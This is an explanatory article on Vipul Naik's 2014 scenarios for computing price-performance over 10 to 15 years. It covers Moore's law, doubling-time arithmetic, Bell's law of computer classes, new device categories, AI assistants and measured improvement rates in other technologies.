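# Three scenarios for computing progress over 10 to 15 years: slowdown to industrial rates, continued fast doubling, or a new paradigm

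## The three scenarios and the arithmetic of doubling

The price-performance of computing is how much computing, in operations per second or bytes of memory, one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It rose very fast for half a century, mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors. In July 2014 Vipul Naik, who was studying forecasting under contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post on the discussion site LessWrong that described three scenarios for the next 10 to 15 years. Progress might slow to the pace of other advanced industries, price-performance might keep doubling with each doubling taking less than five years, or a new kind of computer, such as a quantum computer, might take over.

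### Transistors, chips and nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Circuits of transistors do a computer's arithmetic and hold much of its data. Around 1960, engineers still wired most circuits together by hand from separate parts. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon with the transistors and their wiring formed together on it. The first silicon integrated circuit, which Fairchild Semiconductor announced in 1961, had four transistors (Chris Mack, *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, IEEE Spectrum, 2015). In January 2026, Nvidia announced Rubin, a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. It has 336 billion transistors (*Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors*, SiliconANGLE, 2026), though it is actually two pieces of silicon in one package, according to ServeTheHome.

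Engineers often state a processor's speed in floating-point operations per second. One such operation, a FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication on numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Rubin performs 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, but on numbers of only 4 bits, so that figure is not comparable to the speed of an older machine working with 64-bit numbers. Speed can also rise faster than transistor count. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, and five times its top speed on 4-bit numbers.

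A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length such as 28, 7 or 3 nanometres. That length used to match a feature on the chip. Manufacturers made the key features about 30 percent smaller with each generation, which roughly halved the area of a circuit, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. Names and dimensions began to diverge in the mid-1990s, according to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), and the name is now only a label for the generation. Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011, for example, had gates 26 nanometres long and fins 8 nanometres wide. The Belgian research centre imec has a roadmap that runs to a "0.3 nm" node in 2038, according to Shilov's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). Taken literally, that would be a feature about one and a half silicon atoms across, since Moore notes that one nanometre is scarcely the width of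 five.

### The versions of Moore's law

Gordon Moore was running research at Fairchild when he made the observation now named after him, which was originally about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that each component gets cheaper as more of them share one piece of silicon and one package. Past some point, though, larger circuits are so likely to contain a defect that the manufacturer throws away too many chips, and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is lowest at a size in between. Moore put that size at 50 components in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled each year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. By Mack's account, Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components that year, so his thousandfold extrapolation was off by only a factor of two.

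Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke the growth in chip complexity since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, mostly by leaving less of the chip's surface unused. Moore thought engineers could gain at most another factor of four that way, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

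In its popular form, Moore's law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's article *Moore's law*, the often-quoted 18-month figure comes from Intel executive David House, who was referring to the doubling of chip performance as transistors became both more numerous and faster.

Naik's post separates three versions of Moore's law: the number of transistors on a chip, Moore's original measure of density at the lowest cost per transistor, and Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run faster with no rise in power per unit of area. Dennard scaling had already failed by 2014. Two people can therefore disagree about whether Moore's law is dead while each is right about a different version. New versions also keep appearing. Mack expected the next one to be about combining sensors and other functions on a chip,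 with no steady fall in the cost of a transistor. Imec's 2026 roadmap redefines the law around the size of a cell, a standard small block of circuitry.

### Naik's premise and his three uncertainties

In his scenarios, Naik took it as settled that Moore's law "as we know it" was about to end. The chip industry had similarly forecast, in the 2010 update to its joint roadmap, that growth would slow from the end of 2013. Naik left open how far other technical advances would make up for the loss, whether anybody would pay for them, and how much of the work software could do instead.

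Naik thought engineers might keep computing power growing fast by modifying existing chips, even after Moore's law no longer strictly held. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued that whenever one computing paradigm stops improving, another replaces it, and had named quantum, DNA and three-dimensional computing among the candidates. But Naik gave such paradigms a fairly low probability and thought it highly unlikely that any would be commercially viable within 10 to 15 years. He noted that each would beat an ordinary computer only on special classes of problem, generally ones that split into parallel parts in a particular way.

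Demand mattered to him because companies pay for research out of the sales they expect. He had worked through the economics earlier in 2014, in *Supply, demand, and technological progress*. Suppose a device costs $10 to make and 30 enthusiasts would pay $100 for it. Halving the production cost adds $150 to a profit of $2,700, which will not fund much research. If instead 300 people would pay exactly $10, the same halving raises profit from zero to $1,500. Progress therefore needs ever larger groups of buyers, each willing to pay a bit less than the last, and it can stall if any group is missing.

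Naik believed that ordinary consumers were close to having enough computing power, so the new demand would have to come from companies analysing large amounts of data. A commenter doubted this too, suggesting that companies could just train a model on a small sample. Naik replied that extra data is mostly worth having when the model also uses more features, and that using more features takes a lot more computation. The standard exact method for linear regression takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about a thousand times the arithmetic.

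Naik thought most software had become more efficient, and cited a report by the researcher Katja Grace on progress in algorithms. He rejected the popular complaint that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up, but granted that some programs, perhaps including Microsoft Word, do become bloated because customers pay for new features.

### The scenarios

In the slowdown scenario, price-performance doubles only every 10 to 25 years, a rate Naik considered normal for other cutting-edge industries. He told a commenter that he was not predicting stagnation. Computers would keep improving, but so slowly that he expected a revolutionary product category about once a generation instead of every few years.

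In the fast-doubling scenario, price-performance keeps doubling in less than five years, whatever the source of the gains. The scenario would still hold if transistors stopped shrinking altogether but better designs or cheaper manufacturing kept up that pace.

In the new-paradigm scenario, a different kind of computer becomes practical, and people have to rebuild software and infrastructure around it. Unlike the other two scenarios, it isn't defined by a growth rate. Naik gave it low odds.

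He expected more emphasis on algorithms and on running many processors in parallel, whichever scenario came true. Both have happened. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of three to seven for better algorithms and everything else, including thinner profit margins. As for parallelism, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

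Naik expected reality to combine features of two or more scenarios, with one somewhat dominant, and he did not mean the three to cover every possibility. Later that month he defended the approach in *Claim* (2014), which argued that scenarios suit AI progress better than numerical forecasts do. He thought people should be wary of extending trend lines because a trend that had held for about 50 years now looked ready to break. He chose spans of 10 to 15 years because a century is too long to wait to learn whether a scenario came true. One reader asked why he didn't offer both scenarios and numerical forecasts. He more or less had for two of the three scenarios, which gave doubling times that anyone can check.

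### What a doubling time amounts to

If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it stands at (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting value. It has doubled when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *t* gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Growth of 7.2 percent a year, for example, gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0695, or about 10 years. The gain over *t* years is 2 raised to the power of *t* divided by the doubling time.

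| Doubling time | Annual growth | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 15 years | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 50% | 59 times | 450 times | Fast doubling; AI chips since 2023 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times | 181 times | Fast doubling; the pace of Moore's law |
| 5 years | 15% | 4 times | 8 times | Limit of fast doubling |
| 7 years | 10% | 2.7 times | 4.4 times | Neither scenario |
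| 10 years | 7.2% | 2 times | 2.8 times | Slowdown, upper end |
| 25 years | 2.8% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | Slowdown, lower end |

The fast-doubling scenario roughly includes both a dollar that buys 4 times as much after a decade and one that buys 59 times as much, though these would make for very different worlds. Doubling times between 5 and 10 years, or annual growth between about 7 and 15 percent, fit neither the slowdown scenario nor the fast-doubling one. Many real technologies could fall in this gap, and it would be a mistake to assign them to whichever scenario is nearer.

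Compounding also magnifies small errors. Epoch AI measured growth of 49 percent a year for AI chips, which it rounds to a doubling every 1.7 years. Compounding the 49 percent directly gives a gain of 54 times after 10 years and 396 times after 15, noticeably less than in the table. The uncertainty in the measurement has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, and over a decade those rates give gains of 22 times and 159 times.

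The choice of start and end dates can distort the estimate even more. The 49 percent is an average over three years, 2023 to 2025, and growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew about 6 percent a year, a doubling time of 12 years, and an analyst with only that data would have wrongly picked the slowdown scenario with some confidence. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year.

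Longer records are steadier. Mack estimates that the cost of one transistor on a chip fell from $30, in 2015 dollars, to about a billionth of a dollar in 50 years. The number of transistors a dollar buys therefore doubled about 35 times, or once every 1.4 years. Progress was slower in the decade before 2015. By his figures, the cost of making a given area of silicon rose about 10 percent a year while the area of a transistor shrank about 25 percent a year. Each transistor therefore cost 17.5 percent less every year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), and transistors per dollar doubled about every 3.6 years. So when Naik was writing, transistors per dollar were still within the fast-doubling scenario, but much closer to its slow end than before.

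### McKinsey's alternative

Seven months before Naik's scenarios appeared, the consultancy McKinsey published a different set in *Moore's law: Repeal or renewal?*, by Harald Bauer, Jan Veira and Florian Weig. The paper focuses more on how chipmakers would fare than on computer users. Naik discussed it, as did the economist Timothy Taylor on his blog, Conversable Economist (2014). Its scenarios form a two-by-two grid, based on whether performance keeps improving and whether costs keep falling. If both continue, Moore's law carries on and a handful of companies own all the leading factories. If both stop, chips become a commodity and lagging companies catch up.

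Bauer, Veira and Weig thought the industry was heading for one of the mixed cases, in which chips keep getting faster but transistors stop getting cheaper. They expected this to be temporary, because either new lithography and larger wafers would make transistors cheaper again, or those would fail and performance would eventually stall too.

Naik's single measure combines both of McKinsey's axes into one ratio, so a gain in performance may not show up in it. In the mixed case, a new chip might do twice the work at twice the price. Performance would double but price-performance would not change, which is worse than anything in Naik's slowdown scenario. Price-performance can still improve when the cost per transistor is flat, because designers can get more work out of each transistor. Rubin, for example, gets five times the speed from 1.6 times the transistors, at least in 4-bit arithmetic.

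### The bet, and how to settle it

Naik's readers were more optimistic than he was. One called his view of Moore's law wildly pessimistic. An article Naik quoted had said the law ended at 28 nanometres, and this reader pointed out that Intel was already shipping 22-nanometre processors. Another reader explained that the article meant the cost version of the law. Someone else argued that people had been announcing the end of Moore's law for decades, that it had continued anyway, and that it would probably continue a while longer, perhaps with a brief pause.

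A long run of failed predictions is some reason to distrust the next one, but it is a weaker reason than it seems, because Dennard scaling also held for decades before it failed.

Naik replied that continued progress was quite plausible, which was why he had given it a scenario, but such confidence surprised him when so many computer scientists and engineers were sceptical. He offered a bet, for money or for honour, with details that would depend on the exact claim. Since the other side claimed to be surer, he wanted odds in his favour of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The other side should accept only if they were at least 67 percent sure of winning at 2 to 1, or 80 percent sure at 4 to 1.

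Naik's 10 to 15 years end between July 2024 and July 2029. By December 2026, more than twelve of those years have passed, which is long enough to start checking the scenarios. Over twelve years, a doubling time of under five years means that a dollar buys more than 5.3 times as much computing as in 2014. Under the slowdown scenario, it buys between 1.4 and 2.3 times as much. An increase of between 2.3 and 5.3 times fits neither scenario.

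A bet on the number of transistors would be hard to settle even now. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presents transistor counts through 2025 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers, and concludes that Moore's law is definitely slowing. But the doubling time could rise well above two years and still be under five, and transistor counts don't include price.

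## New kinds of computer, from the minicomputer to the smartphone and after

Naik also tied his scenarios to how often new kinds of computer appear, which is easier to see than a transistor count. He argued that when price-performance doubles quickly, computing keeps becoming cheap enough for new kinds of product, such as the desktop, laptop, smartphone and tablet. He thought fast doubling brought several such categories a decade, and that a slowdown would cut this to about one a generation. The engineer Gordon Bell, who had been writing about the same connection since 1972, estimated a different rate.

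### Bell's law

Bell had helped to start one of these categories. The Chalk River nuclear laboratory in Canada needed a device to monitor a reactor. According to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*, Bell and Edson de Castro, both of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), built a small general-purpose computer and programmed it for the job instead of making a custom controller. A later version became the PDP-8, the first commercially successful minicomputer. It cost a fifth as much as a small IBM System/360 mainframe, and DEC sold thousands to factories, small businesses and laboratories.

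*Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008) defines a computer class as machines in one price range that share a programming environment, a network and a user interface. Under Bell's law, a new, cheaper class forms about once a decade. People use it first for new purposes, and later for work previously done on more expensive classes.

The cycle starts with established manufacturers, who mostly don't use better chips to cut their prices. Bell (2007) explains why in *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, a longer draft of the same paper. In his example, a computer costs 4 units to own, 1 for the machine and 3 for everything else, and does 4 units of work. A new model at the same price with twice the speed gives 8 / 4, or 2 units of work per unit of cost. A new model with the old speed at three-quarters of the price lowers the total cost to 3.75,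 which gives 4 / 3.75, or 1.07. Buyers want the faster machine, so the price of a class stays roughly where it began.

That leaves the cheap end of the market open to newcomers, who build what Bell called a minimal computer, using a small fraction of the transistors that the best chips can hold. In 2007 a useful processor core took fewer than 100,000 transistors, while the largest chips had over a billion. Bell estimated that component density rose a hundredfold each decade, so a machine as capable as one from ten years earlier could be far smaller and cheaper.

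A new, smaller kind of computer is at first too weak to do the larger machines' work, and its buyers use it for other things. DEC's PDP-5 cost $28,000, and its successor, the PDP-8, cost $18,000. *The Price is Right*, from the Computer History Museum, describes how falling minicomputer prices brought in new customers with jobs for which no software existed, some of whom had to write their own. Many competitors also enter the market. Bell counted 92 companies that formed to make minicomputers, and by 2000 only IBM and HP were still making machines in that class.

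The cheap class then sells in much larger volumes, and each doubling of total output cuts its costs by 10 to 15 percent. It also improves faster than the expensive class. By Bell's account, personal computers eliminated nearly all the professional workstations built in the 1980s. Machines that combined several microprocessors displaced minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995. Single-purpose computers fared no better. Wang Laboratories, which had done well selling word processors, filed for bankruptcy in 1992.

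This law is fairly loose. A price range may widen by a factor of 10, and a cheaper sub-class may then extend it by another factor of 5 to 10, so it isn't always clear whether a new machine starts a class or belongs to an old one. One chart in Bell's 2007 draft lists nearly twenty kinds of computer, including pocket calculators and handheld games. That is more than three a decade since 1951, which is much closer to Naik's rate than to Bell's.

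### Launch dates and prices

The table lists one or two early machines for each main category. Most dates and prices come from the Computer History Museum, but the table uses Bell's date for the PDP-8, which the museum lists under 1964. The Science Museum Group's *GRiD Compass laptop computer, 1982-1990* gives the price of the first folding laptop. The iPhone and iPad prices come from Apple announcements (2007) and Apple's *iPad Arrives This Saturday* (2010). The last column is a rough conversion based on the inflation table in Bell's draft.

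| Category | Machine | Year | Launch price | In 2007 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicomputer | DEC PDP-8 | 1965 | $18,000 | about $110,000 |
| Personal computer | Altair 8800 (kit) | 1975 | $297 | about $1,200 |
| Personal computer | TRS-80 | 1977 | $600 | about $2,000 |
| Portable | Osborne 1 | 1981 | $1,795 | about $4,300 |
| Laptop | GRiD Compass | 1982 | $8,000 or more | about $18,500 |
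| Smartphone | IBM Simon | 1993 | $899 | about $1,300 |
| Smartphone | iPhone | 2007 | $499 | $499 |
| Tablet | iPad | 2010 | $499 | a little under $499 |

The dates fit Bell's account better than Naik's. Naik's four examples span 1975 to 2010, with an average interval of almost 12 years. Adding the minicomputer at the start lowers the average to about 11. The count reaches several categories a decade only if it includes devices such as Apple's Newton handheld (1993), the Palm Pilot (1996) and the Kindle (2007). The smartphone later took over most of what such devices did, as Bell expected.

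Prices fit Bell's law less well. In 2007 dollars, the TRS-80 cost about one fifty-fifth as much as the PDP-8, the kind of drop his law describes, but no later machine brought a similar drop. The first laptop cost nine times as much as a TRS-80, and the iPad cost the same as the iPhone. From about 1980, new kinds of computer offered buyers smaller size more than lower prices. The Osborne 1 weighed 24 pounds, and the iPad weighed 1.5.

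### How long a category has to wait

Naik's claim can be made exact with a simple threshold model. Suppose a new category becomes practical once a dollar buys *k* times as much computing as it did when the last category appeared. With a doubling time of *T* years, setting the gain after *t* years, 2^(*t*/*T*), equal to *k* gives:

wait = *T* × log₂(*k*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. A tenfold improvement (*k* = 10) takes 3.32 doublings, so the wait is about 5 years if price-performance doubles every year and a half, and 83 years if it doubles every 25 years.

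| Improvement needed (*k*) | *T* = 1.5 years | *T* = 5 years | *T* = 10 years | *T* = 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 6 times | 4 years | 13 years | 26 years | 65 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 17 years | 33 years | 83 years |
| 100 times | 10 years | 33 years | 66 years | 166 years |

Naik's figure of one category a generation fits the slowdown scenario only if *k* is between 2 and about 6. A generation of 25 years contains one doubling (a factor of 2) at the scenario's slow end and two and a half (a factor of about 6) at its fast end. If *k* is larger, the wait is longer than a generation even at the fast end. No single value in that range gives one category a generation across the whole scenario. For example, *k* = 6 means a wait of 26 years at the fast end and 65 at the slow end.

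With Naik's *k* of 2 to 6 and a doubling time of 1.5 years, a new category appears every 1.5 to 4 years, which is consistent with the "every few years" he described. At the same doubling time, Bell's one class a decade corresponds to *k* = 100. So the two men disagree about how much better computers have to get before people want a new kind.

If the model is right, the record suggests a large *k*. At Chris Mack's long-run rate for transistors per dollar, a doubling every 1.4 years, an 11-year interval between categories contains eight doublings, or a factor of about 250. But eight doublings at the slowdown scenario's rates take 80 to 200 years, which seems too long for the world to go without a new kind of computer. More likely, the timing of many of these products didn't depend on progress in computing.

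### Batteries, screens, networks and software

This is the main objection to the threshold model, and the IBM Simon is the best evidence for it. The Simon had a touchscreen and combined a phone with an organiser, a pager and a fax machine. The Computer History Museum's *IBM/BellSouth Simon Personal Communicator* describes it as the first smartphone and says it was unsuccessful. The Science Museum's *simon says be smart* reports that it sold around 50,000 units before its makers withdrew it after six months.

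The Simon's battery lasted an hour of talking at best, and the Computer History Museum puts it under 30 minutes. The web was new, so downloading apps wasn't practical, and mobile internet barely existed, which is why the phone had a fax function. The phone was also too expensive. If it had only needed ten times as much computing per dollar, a good smartphone should have been possible by about 1998 at Mack's rate. The iPhone came out in 2007, when a dollar bought several hundred times as many transistors.

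Laptops had similar trouble. Apple's Macintosh Portable of 1989 weighed 16 pounds, cost $6,500 and sold poorly, even though reviewers praised its screen and speed. Two years later Apple replaced it with the PowerBook, a complete redesign whose trackball and palm rests became typical of laptops in the 1990s. Fewer than two doublings took place in that time, so the redesign probably mattered more than the cheaper chips.

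The objection is much weaker for the earlier machines. A minicomputer or a TRS-80 plugged into the wall and needed neither a battery nor a network. The personal computer followed directly from the microprocessor. Intel introduced its first microprocessor in 1971, and the Altair, built around a later and more powerful one, went on sale in 1975. The battery problem is also partly a computing problem, because a better chip does the same work with less energy.

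Bell had already conceded much of this. He wrote in his paper that new classes of computer can form only if disks, displays, networks and user interfaces all improve at rates "comparable" to that of chips. He set these technologies aside by assuming that they would keep up.

A more realistic version of the model gives each component its own threshold and doubling time, and the product becomes possible only when the last component reaches its threshold. Suppose a device needs ten times as much computing per dollar and a battery that stores twice as much. If computing doubles every 1.5 years and battery capacity every 10, the chips are ready after 5 years, but the device has to wait 10 years for the battery. If computing slows to a doubling every 5 years, the chips take 17 years, and the device is delayed until then. The slowdown in chips therefore delays the device by 7 years, while the simple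 model would have predicted a delay of 12.

Some of the delay may not depend on improvement in chips. Bell cites a rule of thumb from the chip designer Carver Mead that a new technology takes about 11 years to go from demonstration to use. The Simon appeared 14 years before the iPhone, a similar gap. If a lag like this sets the pace, slower improvement in chips makes no difference until a tenfold improvement takes more than 11 years, which happens once the doubling time passes about 3.3 years. Mack's figures for the decade before 2015 imply a doubling time of 3.6 years, so chips may have become the bottleneck at about the time Naik was writing.

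The tablet is the exception that supports Naik's view. It came three years, or about two doublings, after the iPhone, and it could run on the phone's software and use its app store. A small improvement in computing is enough when nearly everything else is in place.

### Devices since the iPad

If transistors per dollar kept doubling every 3.6 years after 2010, a new category with *k* = 10 would take 12 years to appear. Buyers should then have seen one new kind of device by about 2022 and should expect the next around 2034.

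The smartwatch is the best candidate for a new class of computer. Customers ordered almost a million Apple Watches on the first day in 2015, though critics complained about the battery life and the price. In a 2007 draft, Bell had forecast a "body net" of sensors, displays and implants for 2015. But Apple designed the watch as a companion to the iPhone, which makes it hard to call it a new class.

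Smart speakers arrived at about the same time, with Amazon's Echo in 2014. Bell had expected speech and vision to be built into ordinary objects by 2020, using chips costing $1 to $10 per object. The speakers came early because Amazon recognised speech in its data centres, so the device needed little more than microphones, a loudspeaker and an internet connection.

The market for virtual- and mixed-reality headsets is smaller than enthusiasts hoped, and it is shrinking. One of Naik's readers suggested in 2014 that virtual reality could revive consumers' demand for computing power, since it needs much more than a desktop does. But manufacturers shipped only 548,000 headsets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 23 percent fewer than a year before. The figures are from the research firm IDC, as reported by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026).

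Smart glasses shipments are growing quickly, although research firms disagree about how quickly. Counterpoint Research counted a 263 percent year-on-year increase in the first half of 2026 (Tang, 2026), while Omdia (2026) put the increase at 127 percent, to 4.2 million pairs. IDC, which uses a broader category that includes headsets, counted 7.1 million devices, up 70.5 percent. Growth slowed during those six months, from about 130 percent in the first quarter, as implied by IDC's totals, to 35.3 percent in the second, when China recorded its first decline (TechNode, 2026). Smart glasses still sell in far smaller numbers than phones, which sell more than a billion units a year.

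The glasses people are buying are also much simpler than the device Bell had in mind. He listed "glasses for display", but by Counterpoint's count 96 percent of the AI glasses shipped had no display. Meta made 94 percent of those, according to Horne (2026) in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Glasses without a display are mostly cameras, microphones and speakers in a frame. Shipments of glasses with a display rose 449 percent, but from a low base.

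Display glasses light enough to wear all day would be a much stronger case for a new class. Nobody knows what *k* is for them. If they need ten times as much computing per dollar as in 2026, then under the model they would arrive in about 2031 with a 1.5-year doubling time, 2043 with 5 years and 2060 with 10. Only the first date falls before 2041. These are the earliest dates, since the optics and batteries might take longer, and the rise in memory prices in 2026 pushed the threshold further away.

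### Assistants that run in data centres

AI assistants have spread much faster than any of these devices. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion a week. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion users a month, up from 650 million a year earlier.

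Whether an assistant counts as a new kind of computer depends on how much weight one gives to hardware. It meets much of Bell's definition, because it has its own interface, ordinary conversation, and developers write software on top of it. It has no price range of its own in Bell's sense, because people use it on phones and computers they already have. But Bell's 2007 table lists the World Wide Web as a class, dated 1994, even though people reached it through existing PCs and workstations. By that precedent an assistant is a class too, and it arrived 12 years after the iPad, about when Bell's law predicts a new class.

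The threshold model also gave 2022 as the date for a new category, but the match with ChatGPT's release is a coincidence. The model was about devices getting cheaper, and ChatGPT would have worked just as well if phones had not improved for years. Bell's new classes usually start with the smallest computer anyone can build, but this one started with some of the largest because it needed cheap computing in data centres, where thousands of people can share a chip that none of them would buy.

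The model still applies to assistants if *k* refers to the cost of an answer rather than the price of a device. A tenfold fall in cost takes almost 6 years at the pace Epoch AI measured for AI chips alone, but only 12 to 17 months at the pace Gundlach and colleagues found, which includes better algorithms.

So an assistant should count as a new category for Naik's purposes, since he was asking how often people get something revolutionary, but not as evidence that consumer hardware kept up its old pace. It also weakens the link he drew between new categories and hardware progress. Even if phones and laptops improve only at the slowdown scenario's rate until 2041, new kinds of product can still appear every few years, as long as they need little computing power on the device itself and companies keep paying for the data centres.

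## How fast other industries improve

Naik thought other cutting-edge industries normally take 10 to 25 years to double their price-performance, which is growth of 2.8 to 7.2 percent a year. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT have since collected enough data to check this. Combustion engines, electric motors and many industrial chemicals do improve at about that pace. Solar panels, wind turbines and aircraft have improved faster, doubling every 5 to 10 years, which puts them between Naik's slowdown and fast-doubling scenarios.

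### Measuring improvement

The simplest measure of improvement is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a transistor. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started from a similar set of 66 and found a statistically significant fall in cost for 53 of them. American nuclear power, one of the exceptions, became two or three times more expensive, and coal costs about what it did in 1890.

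These studies use continuous rates. If cost falls as e^(−*kt*), price-performance doubles every ln 2 / *k* years, and Naik's range becomes 2.8 to 6.9 percent a year. About half of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies have rounded rates between 3 and 7 percent. This seems to support Naik's range, but about three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals, and most of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Of the other 14 technologies, five are in the range: geothermal electricity, concentrating solar power, Danish wind turbines, black-and-white televisions and Japanese beer.

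Cost per unit also doesn't capture changes in the product itself. A television set is much better than it used to be, and cleaner electricity costs more to make. Christopher Magee's group at MIT therefore tracked performance per dollar, or per unit of some other constraint such as volume. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the group's rates for 28 technologies. Only four are in Naik's range: combustion engines, electric motors, milling machines and incandescent lamps. Batteries fall just outside it, with a doubling time of 9.9 years. Eighteen of the 28 double in under five years, but this sample is skewed the other way, since most of those 18 are electronics or handle information.

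### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to avoid the problem of hand-picked samples by covering nearly all patented technologies. They took 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which the patent office had classified under two separate systems, and defined a technology domain as the overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other. For example, 20,575 patents are in both the American and the international class for combustion engines. They assigned each patent to its largest overlap and dropped overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains containing 97 percent of the patents.

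They then estimated how fast each domain improves from its patents' centrality. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents run through it. Citation habits vary by year and field, so they compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 shuffled versions of the citation network, and ranked the result from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year. Finally, they fitted a curve to 30 technologies with directly measured rates:

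*k* = e^(6.22*X* − 4.97) × a statistical correction

Here *X* is the average centrality of a domain's patents. Without the correction, an average of 0.5 gives an improvement of 15.5 percent a year, and 0.4 gives 8.3 percent.

The mean improvement rate across all domains is 19.2 percent a year. More than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent, and 82.7 percent by less than 25 percent. The slowest, at 1.9 percent, is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, and the slowest 20 also include candles, handles and hammocks. The fastest, at 228.8 percent, is software for managing networks, and the 20 fastest all involve software. Only 201 domains improve faster than the study's figure for computer chips, 36.5 percent.

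Fast-improving software pulls the mean well above the rate of a typical domain. By Mack's figures, transistors per dollar improved by 19 percent a year in the decade before 2015, so chips had already slowed to the mean for all technologies.

One can estimate the share of domains in Naik's range from the log-normal curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to their results. The share of domains below a rate *k* is:

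Φ( ln((*k* − 0.018) / 0.1014) / 0.9424 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 23.5 percent below the top of Naik's range and 0.6 percent below the bottom, so about 23 percent are inside it. The curve fits only roughly. It puts 52 percent of domains below 12.5 percent a year, when the true figure is over 60, so "about a quarter" is as precise as the answer can be. Fewer than 40 percent of domains double within five years. That leaves more than a third in the gap between the two scenarios.

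Most of these rates are predictions, and they look too high for older machinery. The patent method predicts 14.0 percent for combustion engines, where Magee's group measured 5.7, and 8.8 percent for electric motors, where they measured 3.1. The categories don't match exactly, but errors like these suggest that the true share in Naik's range is more than a quarter. The software predictions are even less reliable. One is 228.8 percent, but the fastest rate anyone had measured directly in the 28 technologies was 65.1 percent, for optical data transmission.

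Singh and his co-authors also found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. They treat patents as a proxy for research effort, so this counts against Naik's view that weak demand would slow computing by reducing its research funding. It isn't strong evidence, because it compares different technologies and doesn't show what happens when one of them loses its funding.

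### From electric motors to LEDs

Most of the rates in the table, including an estimate for corn, come from Barry and colleagues. The figures for US cars and solar panels are from Farmer and Lafond. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives the rate for car engines. The battery rate is calculated from price surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF.

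| Technology | Measure | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 1.2–2.4% | 29–58 years |
| Electric motors | Performance | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Incandescent lamps | Performance | 4.5% | 15 years |
| Combustion engines | Performance | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Car engines, 1896–1971 | Power per dollar | 7.1% | 9.7 years |
| US cars | Cost | 8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines | Performance | 9.2% | 7.5 years |
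| Solar panels since 1980 | Cost per watt | 10% | 7 years |
| Aircraft | Performance | 12.2% | 6 years |
| Lithium-ion battery packs, 2010–2026 | Cost per kilowatt-hour | 16% | 4.4 years |
| LEDs | Performance | 36.2% | 1.9 years |
| Processors | Performance | 36.3% | 1.9 years |

Lighting shows that an industry doesn't have one natural rate of improvement. Incandescent lamps took 15 years to improve twofold, while LEDs, which are semiconductors, took less than two. People wanted light in both cases, but LEDs produce it through different physics.

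The measured rate of improvement for batteries depends on the years chosen. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports an inflation-adjusted fall from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, which means the battery capacity a dollar buys doubled every 4.0 years on average. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 price 92 percent below 2010, but including that year's increase lengthens the average doubling time to about 4.4 years.

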